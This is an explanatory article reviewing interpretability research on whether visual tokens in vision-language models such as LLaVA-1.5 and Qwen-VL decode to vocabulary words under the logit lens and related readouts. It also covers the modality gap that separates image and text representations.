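# Do visual tokens live in a language model's vocabulary space?

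## How images enter a language model and how its hidden states are read as words

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Most combine a language model, first trained on text alone, with an image-processing front end added later. The language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The front end turns a picture into vectors of the same length, which the language model processes alongside the text vectors. Each image vector is called a visual token and represents one small patch of the picture or a few neighbouring patches.

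Visual tokens pass through layers trained on text, which raises the question of whether they become something like words along the way. The logit lens, the best known of several simple tools for reading a text model's hidden states as vocabulary items, sometimes returns "cat" at the patches of a photograph that show a cat. This result is hard to interpret because the claim that an image "lives in the model's vocabulary space" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

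### One image through LLaVA-1.5

This literature usually studies LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. They built it from two existing networks, the vision encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 and the language model Vicuna. Vicuna is a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned for chat, and LLaVA-1.5 uses it with either 7 or 13 billion parameters.

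Software first crops the picture to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts the square into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels, and its 24 layers convert each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. CLIP's developers trained it to give matching vectors to images and their captions, so language has already influenced these vectors to some degree. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that every patch can draw on every other one inside the encoder. The vector for a cat's ear may therefore also hold information about a sofa elsewhere in the picture.

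The projector, a small trained module, converts each vector of 1,024 numbers to the width Vicuna requires. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes the LLaVA-1.5 projector as a two-layer network with a GELU nonlinearity. It processes each patch separately. In the larger version, it converts a 576 × 1,024 table of numbers into a 576 × 5,120 table, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). Other models use attention-based projectors, some of which also reduce the number of vectors.

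A tokenizer splits the prompt's text into tokens, and the model looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row per vocabulary item. A visual token's vector doesn't have to match any of these rows and can be any point in the same space.

The model then strings everything together,

$$X = [\,p_1, \dots, p_{576},\; e_1, \dots, e_M\,],$$

with $p$ for visual tokens and $e$ for word embeddings, and sends the sequence through the layers of the language model (32 of them in the 7-billion version). Nothing in those layers marks a position as image or text. The layers are causal, which means that each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, note a useful consequence: where the image comes before the question, the vectors at image positions cannot depend on what the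 user asks.

All this describes adapter-based models. Developers train an early-fusion model as a single network on image and text tokens from the start, rather than attaching a vision component to a finished language model.

In 2021, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained a vision encoder from scratch, on about three million captioned images, until its output made the language model write the right caption (*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*). Their system, Frozen, represented each image as just two vectors. A year later, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze the vision encoder too and trained only a linear map between it and the language model GPT-J (*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*). This produced competitive captions. It partly worked even with BEIT, an encoder trained without any language,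 though the captions tended to misidentify the exact kind of object while getting coarse visual properties right. In 2023, Liu, Li and colleagues introduced the original LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*), which also began with a single linear map but then updated the language model itself on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. LLaVA-1.5 followed the same year with the two-layer projector and more data.

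### Hidden states and the logit lens

The hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ of the language model. At layer 0 it is just the input, either a row of $W_E$ or a projector output. Each layer then adds to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention brings in from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small network that works on position $i$ alone. After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary item. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

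The logit lens applies this last step too early. One takes the hidden state after some middle layer $\ell$ and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big),$$

then looks at which words come out on top. There is nothing to train.

Why should this give anything but noise? Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out the reasoning for text. Because each layer only adds to a running sum, the model's real output scores are

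$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \big(a_i^{k} + f_i^{k}\big)\Big),$$

and the logit lens is the same expression with the sum set to zero. It shows what the model would output if the remaining layers contributed nothing. The last layer has to leave behind a state that the unembedding can read, since training scores exactly that readout at every position of every text. If the layers get there by many small steps in the same direction, an intermediate state is a rough draft of the final one.

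The logit lens works only if a model's layers use similar coordinates. If a network computed the same function but rotated all its vectors at each layer, the lens would return gibberish. Real models mostly don't do this, because adding a small update to a vector leaves the coordinates alone, and learning to rotate them would make training harder without improving the output. But the coordinates do drift between layers. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input word in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favours some vocabulary items over others. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word distribution it produced was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068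 bits on the same measure. The lens also sets the later layers' updates to zero, which is somewhat arbitrary because they may be far from zero on average. Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer.

So even on text, the logit lens can miss information that is present. At a word's position, it tends to show the next word, because the model is trained to predict that word there. This creates a further problem for images, because a patch in the middle of a picture is followed by another patch, which has no entry in the vocabulary.

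### No loss at image positions

The training objective for the original LLaVA is the usual one for language models, with a restriction on where it applies:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}} \log p\big(x_t \mid \text{image},\, x_{<t}\big).$$

Liu and colleagues compute the training loss only on the tokens of the assistant's answer, so the model's next-token predictions at the image positions are not scored. The first training stage uses 595,000 image-caption pairs to train only the projector, with the language model and the encoder frozen. Liu and colleagues describe this stage as aligning image features with the word embeddings, but the loss has no term that measures this alignment. Any projector output that gets the frozen language model to write the caption lowers the loss, whether or not it resembles a word embedding.

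Training reaches the image positions indirectly. Text positions attend to image positions, so the gradient from an error in the caption flows back through attention to the image vectors that contributed to it. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues wrote this out for Frozen, where the only gradient an image vector receives is that of the caption's log-probability. Training therefore adjusts a visual token to help predict later text, with no separate objective to make it readable as a word at its own position.

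The training loss does not depend on the final layer's state at an image position, even indirectly. Attention in the final layer $L$ uses the states that layer $L-1$ produced, so no text position draws on the final state at an image position. That state is used only to predict the next token, and the loss excludes predictions at image positions. The gradient of the loss with respect to that state is therefore exactly zero. If the logit lens decodes the state as "cat", no term in the loss rewarded that prediction.

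Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, propose to ask for it. They use bounding boxes to mark the set $B$ of patches that show an object with name $v$, and add to the ordinary objective the term

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B} -\log p(v\mid h_s^{L}) \;+\; \frac{1}{|\bar B|}\sum_{s\in \bar B} -\log\big(1-p(v\mid h_s^{L})\big),$$

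where $\bar B$ contains all the other patches and $p$ is the logit-lens probability at the last layer. The term pushes patches inside the box towards the object's name and patches outside it away from the name. With a weight of 0.5 on this term, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a model from Alibaba) gave sharper maps of where the object is. Their unmodified Qwen model often gave poor ones.

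Esmaeilkhani and Latecki partly attribute the poor maps to language tokens mixing into the visual ones. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up they describe, in which the image precedes the text and the mask is causal, so text positions can take information from image positions but cannot pass any back. The missing loss seems a better explanation. Success after this fine-tuning is also weak evidence about ordinary models, because the fine-tuning optimises the quantity that the maps display.

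The lens may still work on images. The model processes image positions with the same weights it uses for words, and training on text shaped those weights to move their input towards something the unembedding can read. They may do the same to a vector from the projector if it is similar enough to the vectors they usually receive. Neo and colleagues tried the lens on LLaVA-1.5 and got object names in the later layers, a result they called surprising for roughly the reasons above. They suggest that building up vocabulary concepts layer by layer may be a general property of these networks that carries over to images. That is a reasonable guess, but it is an empirical one and might not hold for a different model or projector.

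### Four meanings of "living in vocabulary space"

In the most literal sense, a visual token would live in vocabulary space if the projector placed it near the rows of $W_E$, so that the vector for the patch with the cat was close to the embedding of "cat". The embedding lens tests this by computing the cosine similarity (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) between the visual token and every row of $W_E$, then listing the closest words. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) argues for using this lens because, when the unembedding returns an apt word from a middle layer, one can't tell whether the meaning was already in the projector's output or the language model added it. One can apply the embedding lens straight after the projector, before the language model's layers process the token.

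Decoding to apt words through the unembedding $W_U$ is a separate property from lying near a word in the input embedding table $W_E$. In Vicuna the two tables have different contents, so a state can score well against one and badly against the other. They are also used at opposite ends of the network, so a state that starts far from every word embedding may still become readable thirty layers later.

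Both tests compare a visual token with isolated vocabulary items. But inside a language model, a word's hidden state soon stops resembling its entry in either table, because every layer adds context. "Bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different hidden state from "bank" in one about loans. A third test therefore checks whether visual tokens lie near contextual text states, the hidden states of words in actual sentences. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of that name for this comparison and applies all three readouts to 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the patch or the wider picture. Averaged over models and layers, it accepted 68% of visual tokens for LatentLens, 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. The three readouts used the same vectors and differed only in what they compared them with,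 so a low score on one readout is poor evidence that a visual token has no nameable content.

A visual token can score high and still lie far from text, because each readout returns its top five words no matter how far away they are. For example, a token's closest word can be "cat" even when the token is well outside the region that text vectors occupy. Whether a vector decodes as the right word and whether it lies close to text are therefore separate measurements.

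The strongest claim is that the model uses visual tokens as it uses words. No readout can establish this, because a readout only inspects vectors, not what later computation does with them. Krojer and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study whether their readings affect the model's behaviour. The evidence has to come from interventions and from errors. When Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens on and around an object with an average vector, over 70% of the LLaVA-1.5 descriptions that had mentioned the object no longer did. The model clearly needs those positions, but this doesn't show that it needs them in the form of the words a lens returns. Merullo and colleagues successfully steered a language model with "soft prompts" that, by their account, match no vocabulary item.

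A model can also fail to use readable content. Veikherman and colleagues looked at wrong answers to questions about an object's colour, material or shape, and trained a probe on vocabulary rankings to check whether the image positions still held the right answer. They estimate that these positions held it in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The lower bounds, which allow for mistakes by the probe, are 77.5% and 61.0%, given an assumption about how the probe behaves when the evidence is made easier or harder to see. At the final layer, no text position can use what a visual token holds, even if the token decodes as "cat" with near certainty.

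## What the unembedding returns at image positions, layer by layer

### Object words in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues reported the first detailed results from applying the logit lens to visual tokens. They ran photographs through LLaVA-1.5 and recorded the highest-scoring vocabulary item at every image position and layer. In the later layers, many of these items described the patch, even though training applies no loss at image positions. In a photograph of a patterned sweater, some patches gave "swe", the first piece of "sweater", and others gave "diam" and "cross", which fit the pattern. In a picture of a child in a go-kart, patches gave "look" and "gaz", presumably the start of "gaze".

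Neo and colleagues measured this effect on 170 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Each photograph contained an object about half the image's width and a third of its height. For each one, they found the layer at which the largest share of the object's patches decoded to the name of its class. On average, 23.7% of the patches did so at that layer. The best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33, which seems to count the input as a layer.

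The 23.7% figure is biased in both directions. Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph pushes it up, and the average at any one fixed layer can't be higher. Counting a patch only when its top vocabulary item is the class name pushes it down. For example, a patch on a person that decoded to "swe" would have counted as a miss. Still, the figure is far above chance, because a random item from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would almost never be the right class name. The measure covers only patches on the object, so it doesn't rule out the word appearing elsewhere in the picture.

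Neo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from Alibaba, with 253 photographs. The best layer was again late (25.1 of 29 on average), but only 6.5% of the tokens decoded to the class name. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, this model had some correct readings even in its early layers, and Neo and colleagues suggest that its projector may provide a better starting point. Because decoding improved towards later layers in both models, they infer that adapter-based models in general refine visual tokens this way. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially since Qwen2-VL-2B's rate was only about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's.

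On a photograph of a switch, intermediate layers decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. This surprised Neo and colleagues because earlier work on Llama models had found English words in the middle layers even when the text was in another language. On a picture of apples, number words appeared at background patches, as if the model had stored a count there. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens, the model's description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the numbers can't have come from those patches. They may be a by-product of the language model's processing, as Neo and colleagues suggest. A decoded word that fits the image therefore isn't always a description of the patch at that position.

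Veikherman and colleagues later found the same progression within individual objects. They sampled five visual tokens inside each labelled object and followed the top word through the layers. The tokens on a plate gave nothing useful in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward, so the lens can reveal colour and shape as well as the object's name. Such words appeared at different depths for different objects. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found that the plain logit lens was still noisy through the early and middle layers of recent models such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B.

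Neo and colleagues interpret the improvement with depth as a sign that the language model gradually turns visual tokens into something word-like. But the states may only be moving into coordinates that the unembedding can read. The lens also fails in early layers on text, and LatentLens scores much higher on the same vectors, which suggests that this change of coordinates explains a good part of the improvement.

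### Caption words appear and then fade

In *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) decoded the visual tokens at each layer of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's projector uses attention to extract the image features relevant to the user's instruction. They used 400 images from COCO and 400 from Winoground, a hand-built set of images and captions, and measured recall, the share of words in the human caption that appear among the decoded words.

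Recall rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then began to fall at about layer 33. Wei and colleagues don't say which model these figures come from, but it is probably a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, because the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has only 32. The peak would then lie about four-fifths of the way through the network, close to where Neo and colleagues found the best layer in LLaVA-1.5.

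This score is looser than the one Neo and colleagues used because it pools the decoded words over the whole image, so a match on "dog" may not come from the patches that show the dog. Captions also contain words such as "a" and "on", and Wei and colleagues don't mention filtering them out, so part of the recall may come from words with no visual content.

Wei and colleagues speculate that caption words fade in the last layers because the middle layers encode what the image means and the last ones prepare the output. They cite two other drops near the end, in the similarity between image and text states and in the attention from the last text token to the tokens before it.

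Their account fits how the model works. Text training shaped the last layers to turn a representation of the current word into a prediction of the next one, and the loss never corrects that prediction at image positions. The late layers could therefore replace "dog" with a generic continuation while the information about the dog remains in the vector in another form. But the model could also discard that information, and a recall curve would look the same in both cases.

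### Nine trained pairs, six released models and a judge

LLaVA-1.5 pairs just one vision encoder with one language model, and that language model had already learned from images. To study how language models trained only on text process visual tokens, Krojer and colleagues combined three of them (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training a projector for each of the nine pairs. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, but DINOv2 learned from images alone, so any match between its vectors and words can't come from language in the encoder's training.

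Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector, a three-layer network, for 12,000 steps with eight images each, on detailed captions that averaged 167 words. To check that the resulting models could describe images, they had GPT-4o rate the models' captions from 1 to 10. The pairs with CLIP and SigLIP averaged 6.8, and those with DINOv2 averaged 4.4. For comparison, Alibaba's fully trained Qwen2-VL-7B scored 8.5.

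They added six released models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, Molmo-7B-D, Molmo-72B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Developers usually update the language model at some stage when building such systems, so these six test whether the findings from the frozen pairs carry over to models that people use.

Scoring was the harder problem, because an apt word can be a class name, a colour, a material or an activity. Matching against a list of object names, as earlier studies did, misses most of these. This is why Krojer and colleagues relied on a GPT-5 judge. For each visual token, the judge received the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, an enlarged crop of the box, and the readout's five best words. It then sorted the words that fitted into three groups:

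- concrete, for something visible inside the box
- abstract, for a related idea such as an emotion or an activity
- global, for something visible elsewhere in the image

A token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words fit. A sky patch passes if one of its words names a car at the bottom of the picture, and words semantically related to the image as a whole also count under the prompt. The scores therefore measure whether the readout returns something relevant to the picture, which is a weaker property than naming what is in the patch.

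To validate GPT-5 as the judge, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves: 360 from the logit lens, 360 from the embedding lens and 300 from LatentLens. An average of 1.8 people looked at each case. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. Together, these figures imply that about half the cases would have matched by chance. Because GPT-5 disagreed with people in roughly one case out of six, its scores can separate 10% from 70% but can't rank readouts a few points apart. Krojer and colleagues scored 100 patches per model and layer, so each value also has a sampling error of up to about ten percentage points either way.

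With the logit lens, the judge accepted fewer than 25% of visual tokens in the early layers of all nine pairs. Acceptance rose sharply in the later layers for most pairs, and all three OLMo pairs reached 60 to 80% at layers 24 and 30. LLaMA3 with DINOv2, LLaMA3 with SigLIP, and Qwen2 with SigLIP never showed this rise. On the six released models, the logit lens typically averaged between 11 and 35% over all layers.

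The pairs without a late rise are informative because some of them write good captions. The table lists their logit-lens scores, averaged over layers, and their caption ratings, with the OLMo and CLIP pair for comparison.

| Language model and encoder | Tokens interpretable with the logit lens | Caption rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 7.1% | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 4.46 |
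| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8% | 6.77 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3% | 6.60 |

LLaMA3 with SigLIP has the lowest lens score here and the second-best captions of all nine pairs. A language model can evidently produce good captions from visual tokens that the unembedding can't decode at any layer. The lens score depends at least as much on the language model and its coordinates as on what the tokens contain.

When Krojer and colleagues applied LatentLens to a projector trained for only 100 steps, the judge still accepted about 12% of its tokens, a level they call near-random. The near-random level for the logit lens may be lower, because it often returns fragments that no judge would accept for any picture. Even so, averages of 7 to 11% are hard to distinguish from noise, though the late OLMo scores are clearly above it.

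### Next words and word fragments

Some readings that look like failures come from the lens's tendency to show the next word instead of the current one.

Pictures of written text make it easy to see when the logit lens returns a prediction of the next word, because both the word in a patch and its likely continuation are known. Krojer and colleagues showed such a picture to OLMo paired with CLIP. At one visual token where LatentLens returned "couch", the word in the image, the logit lens returned "potato". Elsewhere the logit lens returned "Tomato", which they describe as a correct prediction of the next word in the picture. "Potato" is a bad description of the patch, but it would be an odd prediction unless the state contained something very like "couch". A judge who compares the lens's output with the patch would mark this token as uninterpretable.

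The effect is harder to spot in ordinary photographs. English text often continues with a comma or "in" after "bench", so a patch that the model has recognised as a bench could decode to punctuation. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches at layers 26 to 28 tended to decode to tokens such as ",", "a" and "in". The paper attributes this to a bias that all text states share and that overwhelms the visual content. After the researchers removed this component from the states, patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These selected examples don't show how often the correction works. They also don't rule out the next-word explanation, since a general tendency to predict common function words may make up much of the shared component.

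Function words can also mean that the patch contains nothing to name. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, noticed that background patches often decoded to generic function words. So a comma from the lens may come from a well-recognised object, a bias towards common words, or a blank wall, and the lens output alone isn't enough to tell which.

Word fragments are a separate problem, because tokenizers split many words into several vocabulary items. Krojer and colleagues give the example of "belfry", which becomes "b", "elf" and "ry". Even if a state represents a belfry perfectly, the lens can at best return "b", which readers would not recognise as a church tower. LatentLens avoids this because its reference states come from whole sentences, so one can look up the full word. Neo and colleagues completed fragments with what they call an educated guess, for example "diam" as "diamond".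 The guesses are plausible, but whoever makes them can see the picture, which makes a match more likely.

Cho and Kim used a list of 403 names and synonyms for COCO's 80 object categories. Only 176 of them are single tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vocabulary, so more than half of these everyday words can't appear whole in the model's lens output, however clear the picture.

Many other outputs have no visible relation to the image. Krojer and colleagues published a random sample of readings to show that they hadn't picked favourable ones. At layer 16 of Qwen2 with DINOv2, the lens's top three for one patch were "CascadeType", "=nil" and "oppon", two pieces of program code and a word fragment. At layer 24 of LLaMA3 with CLIP, a patch gave "GOLD", a code identifier and "HEST". "GOLD" may well be right, since LatentLens returned colour words for the same patch. Keeping only the readings with high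 logits doesn't solve the problem, because Krojer and colleagues found that a higher logit didn't necessarily come with a more interpretable word.

### Open and closed word lists

If fragments, code and commas crowd out the useful words, one remedy is to remove them from the competition. The analyst chooses a set $C$ of candidate words and renormalises the lens's probabilities within it:

$$p_C(w\mid h) = \frac{p(w\mid h)}{\sum_{w'\in C} p(w'\mid h)}, \qquad w\in C.$$

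The hidden state and the relative order of the candidates stay the same, so if "dog" scored above "chair" in the full vocabulary, it still does. But "dog" can now rank first even if it ranked 900th in the full vocabulary.

Cho and Kim measured how restricting the vocabulary changes the results. They ran 500 COCO images through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and applied the unembedding to the final-layer states of all 173,173 visual tokens, once with the full vocabulary of 151,665 items and once with only the 176 single-token object words. The top-ranked word named an object annotated anywhere in the image for 2.03% of visual tokens with the full vocabulary and 40.44% with the object words alone.

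Cho and Kim conclude that visual tokens encode rich object-level semantics and that the right constraint reliably reveals them. But a closed list also makes hits much more likely by chance, and their comparison has no chance baseline. The 176 words cover 62 categories, or nearly three words per category, so an image with three kinds of object has about eight correct words. The chance columns below give a rough baseline, assuming exactly eight correct words and a random order of the vocabulary.

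| Top words considered | Full vocabulary, measured | Full vocabulary, chance | 176 words, measured | 176 words, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03% | 0.005% | 40.44% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 7.87% | 0.03% | 69.56% | 21% |
| 10 | 12.38% | 0.05% | 79.78% | 38% |
| 30 | 21.72% | 0.16% | 89.24% | 78% |

The 89% in the last row is only slightly better than a random ordering of the list would give. The top-word result is much more convincing, at about nine times chance. With the full vocabulary, the top word was correct about 400 times as often as chance would predict. The full-vocabulary result is therefore better relative to chance, despite its much lower percentage, because cutting the vocabulary by a factor of more than 800 raised the hit rate only by a factor of 20.

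A random order is also too weak a baseline. A model that favoured the word "person" at every image position, regardless of content, would score a hit on every patch of every photograph with a person in it, and COCO has many of those. A stricter baseline would pair each token with the annotations of a different image. Without one, it isn't clear how much of the 40% depends on the picture.

A decoded word also counts as correct if it names an object elsewhere in the image. If an image contains a dog, for example, a patch of carpet that decodes to "dog" is a hit. This may be reasonable for Cho and Kim's purpose of finding visual information that can improve captions, but it makes the result weak evidence that individual tokens name their own patches.

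The closed list also means that a patch of sky has to decode to some object, because "blue", "cloud" and "," aren't on the list. Cho and Kim also tried a hand-made list of environment words such as "river", "mountain" and "tree" and got sensible labels for scenery. In both cases the analyst decides what kind of word can be returned, and the state only determines which one. The test shows that a visual token can help to tell a dog from a sofa, but an open reading would have to find "dog" in the model's whole vocabulary.

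The choice of layer probably contributes to the low open score. Cho and Kim read the final layer, while Neo and colleagues found the best readings in the related Qwen2-VL-2B a few layers earlier. Cho and Kim also counted every patch, not only those on a labelled object. Their 2.03% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% from Qwen2-VL-2B or with the 60 to 80% that GPT-5 accepted for OLMo.

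A closed reading is more persuasive when it includes a control. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024), which appeared at about the same time as the study by Neo and colleagues, fixes one object word $o$ in advance and takes its highest lens probability over all image positions and layers:

$$c_o = \max_{i,\,\ell}\; p(o\mid h_i^{\ell}).$$

The researchers found that the maximum value was higher for objects in the picture than for objects that weren't there. Some high values are bound to occur by chance among thousands of readings, but chance affects both groups equally. The patches with the highest values for a word also tended to be where the object was. This supports a link between the lens's output and the image, even though the word need not rank first at any position.

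The plain logit lens fails in the early layers even when the word is chosen in advance. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* compared images with and without each COCO object, scoring each image at each layer by the highest probability of the object's name at any image position. The scores began to separate the two groups only in the late layers. Competition from commas and code fragments can't explain this, because the object's name didn't have to outrank other tokens.

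For each word the model writes, Cho and Kim's method, ReVisiT, considers only the words to which the model already gives at least a small fraction of the top candidate's probability. It then picks the visual token whose distribution over those words is closest to the model's own, and combines the two distributions by adding their log-probabilities. On a captioning test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised the F1 score, which measures how well the objects in the caption match those in the image, from 79.85 to 81.16. With the same procedure over the full vocabulary, F1 fell to 1.52. The restriction leaves only words that fit the text so far, so the visual token only has to adjust their relative probabilities.

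## The difference in direction between image and text vectors

Restricting the lens to a short word list hides the commas and code fragments but doesn't explain why they appear. The same few tokens often rank highest at patches that show quite different things, so the cause may be something those patches have in common. Image vectors do share a large component that separates them from text vectors. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

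### The modality gap in CLIP

The term comes from research on models such as CLIP, which supplies LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder. CLIP has one network for images and another for captions, and each outputs a single vector of length 1. Its contrastive training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. One might expect a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" to end up in almost the same place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found instead that images and captions occupy two completely separate regions. They took 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO and defined the gap as the difference between the average image vector $x$ and the average caption vector $y$:

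$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

Its length was 0.82, where the largest possible value is 2.

Part of the gap exists before training. The outputs of a deep network tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the input, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. For an untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.99. Different random starting weights gave different cones even on identical data, so the outputs of CLIP's image and text networks start out pointing in different directions.

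Contrastive training then keeps the image and text vectors apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted the two sets towards each other, the loss rose, except at high temperatures, where closing the gap lowered it. Temperature is a parameter that controls how sharply the loss separates similar candidates. They also trained CLIP from scratch, once with ordinary starting weights and once after rotating the caption vectors onto the image vectors. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, so training can produce a large gap by itself. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also found a gap at the end of training in a simulation that excluded the causes proposed earlier. The causes remain in dispute, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other candidates, including insufficient training and biased information in the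 training data.

CLIP works well despite the gap. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with one caption per class and picks the most similar caption, so only the captions' ranking by similarity matters. Liang and colleagues slightly improved accuracy on one image dataset by widening the gap and on another by narrowing it.

### Image and text states inside a language model

A gap between image and text vectors in CLIP doesn't guarantee one in LLaVA, and its causes in CLIP may not apply there. CLIP's gap is between one vector per picture and one per caption, and the training loss acts directly on their similarity. In LLaVA, the language model receives hundreds of vectors per picture, its text vectors come from its own embedding matrix, and no term in the loss compares the two. The projector could also cancel an offset in the encoder's output by adding a constant to every vector.

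Researchers also use the term "modality gap" for different measurements. *MaLoRA* (2025) uses it for the distance between the average image key and the average text key, where keys are the vectors that attention matches queries against. In *TokenSwap* (2026), it is the drop in accuracy when images replace words in a question.

Image and text vectors already point in very different directions when they enter the language model. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, sampled one image vector and one text vector from each of 200 examples in recent models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma-3 families. The average cosine was 0.21 within a modality and 0.02 across modalities. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions would give a cosine of about 0.02, so the image and text directions are nearly unrelated rather than opposed.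 A linear classifier separated the two kinds of vector perfectly.

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, measured the separation between image and text vectors across layers. They kept language models of up to 7 billion parameters frozen and trained modules that connected them to image, video and audio encoders. They also trained variants of LLaVA-1.5, including LLaVA-1.5-4, which has a frozen Vicuna and an attention-based projector. For each example, they averaged the image states and the caption states separately at a given layer, then took the cosine between the two averages.

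States from the same modality were highly similar to each other, but the cosine similarity between image and text states was only about 0.1 for Vicuna in the single-task set-up and 0.15 for LLaVA-1.5-4. Shukor and Cord conclude that image and text states occupy separate narrow cones, and that the model never completely translates one into the other.

The similarity was much higher, at 0.45 and 0.58, among the vectors computed within a layer before they are added to the running sum, and it peaked after attention. Some of this similarity is expected, because text positions that follow an image take in information from it through attention.

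Shukor and Cord also found that similarity rises with depth, especially in the middle layers. They measured this differently, using the highest cosine similarity between any image state and any caption state in an example. One well-matched pair can raise this maximum while the two groups as a whole stay apart. With frozen models trained on a single task, the average and minimum over all pairs did not show the same pattern. So separate cones and rising similarity are compatible, partly because the two results come from different statistics.

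Later studies confirm the separation in newer models but not a steady rise in similarity. *ERASE* (2026) compared average image and text states in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and found that their similarity rose early, dropped, and then recovered towards the deeper layers. *MoDES* (2025) found a consistent gap across layers in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that the direction separating image and text states in Qwen3-VL-8B was almost identical to the direction in which the model's states vary most (an absolute cosine of about 0.999) from layer 6 to layer 33.

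Image and text vectors can be close together in some regions even when they are far apart on average. *Through the LENS* (2026) divided hidden states into thousands of local groups and counted those with a substantial share of both images and text. LLaVA had none at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29, only 5.7% of the total. The images and text in the mixed groups were related in meaning. For example, one group combined pictures of rockets with text about space launches. In Qwen3-VL, mixing rose, fell and rose again across the layers, possibly because that model adds extra visual features in its early layers.

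Even when similarity rises, shared content may not be the cause. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced every visual token with random noise of the same length in 13 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Median accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 85.4% to 39.0%, about the same as with no image. Yet four standard measures of image-text similarity did not reliably distinguish the noise from real images. One measure finds the main directions of variation in each modality and takes the cosine of the closest pair. Its median was 0.705 for real images and 0.830 for noise.

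Wang and colleagues trace this to the feed-forward networks, which apply the same weights at image and text positions. These weights amplify some output directions more than others, so they push the output for any input towards those directions. If image and text outputs both lie within 10 degrees of a common axis, they are at most 20 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity is at least about 0.94, whatever the image shows.

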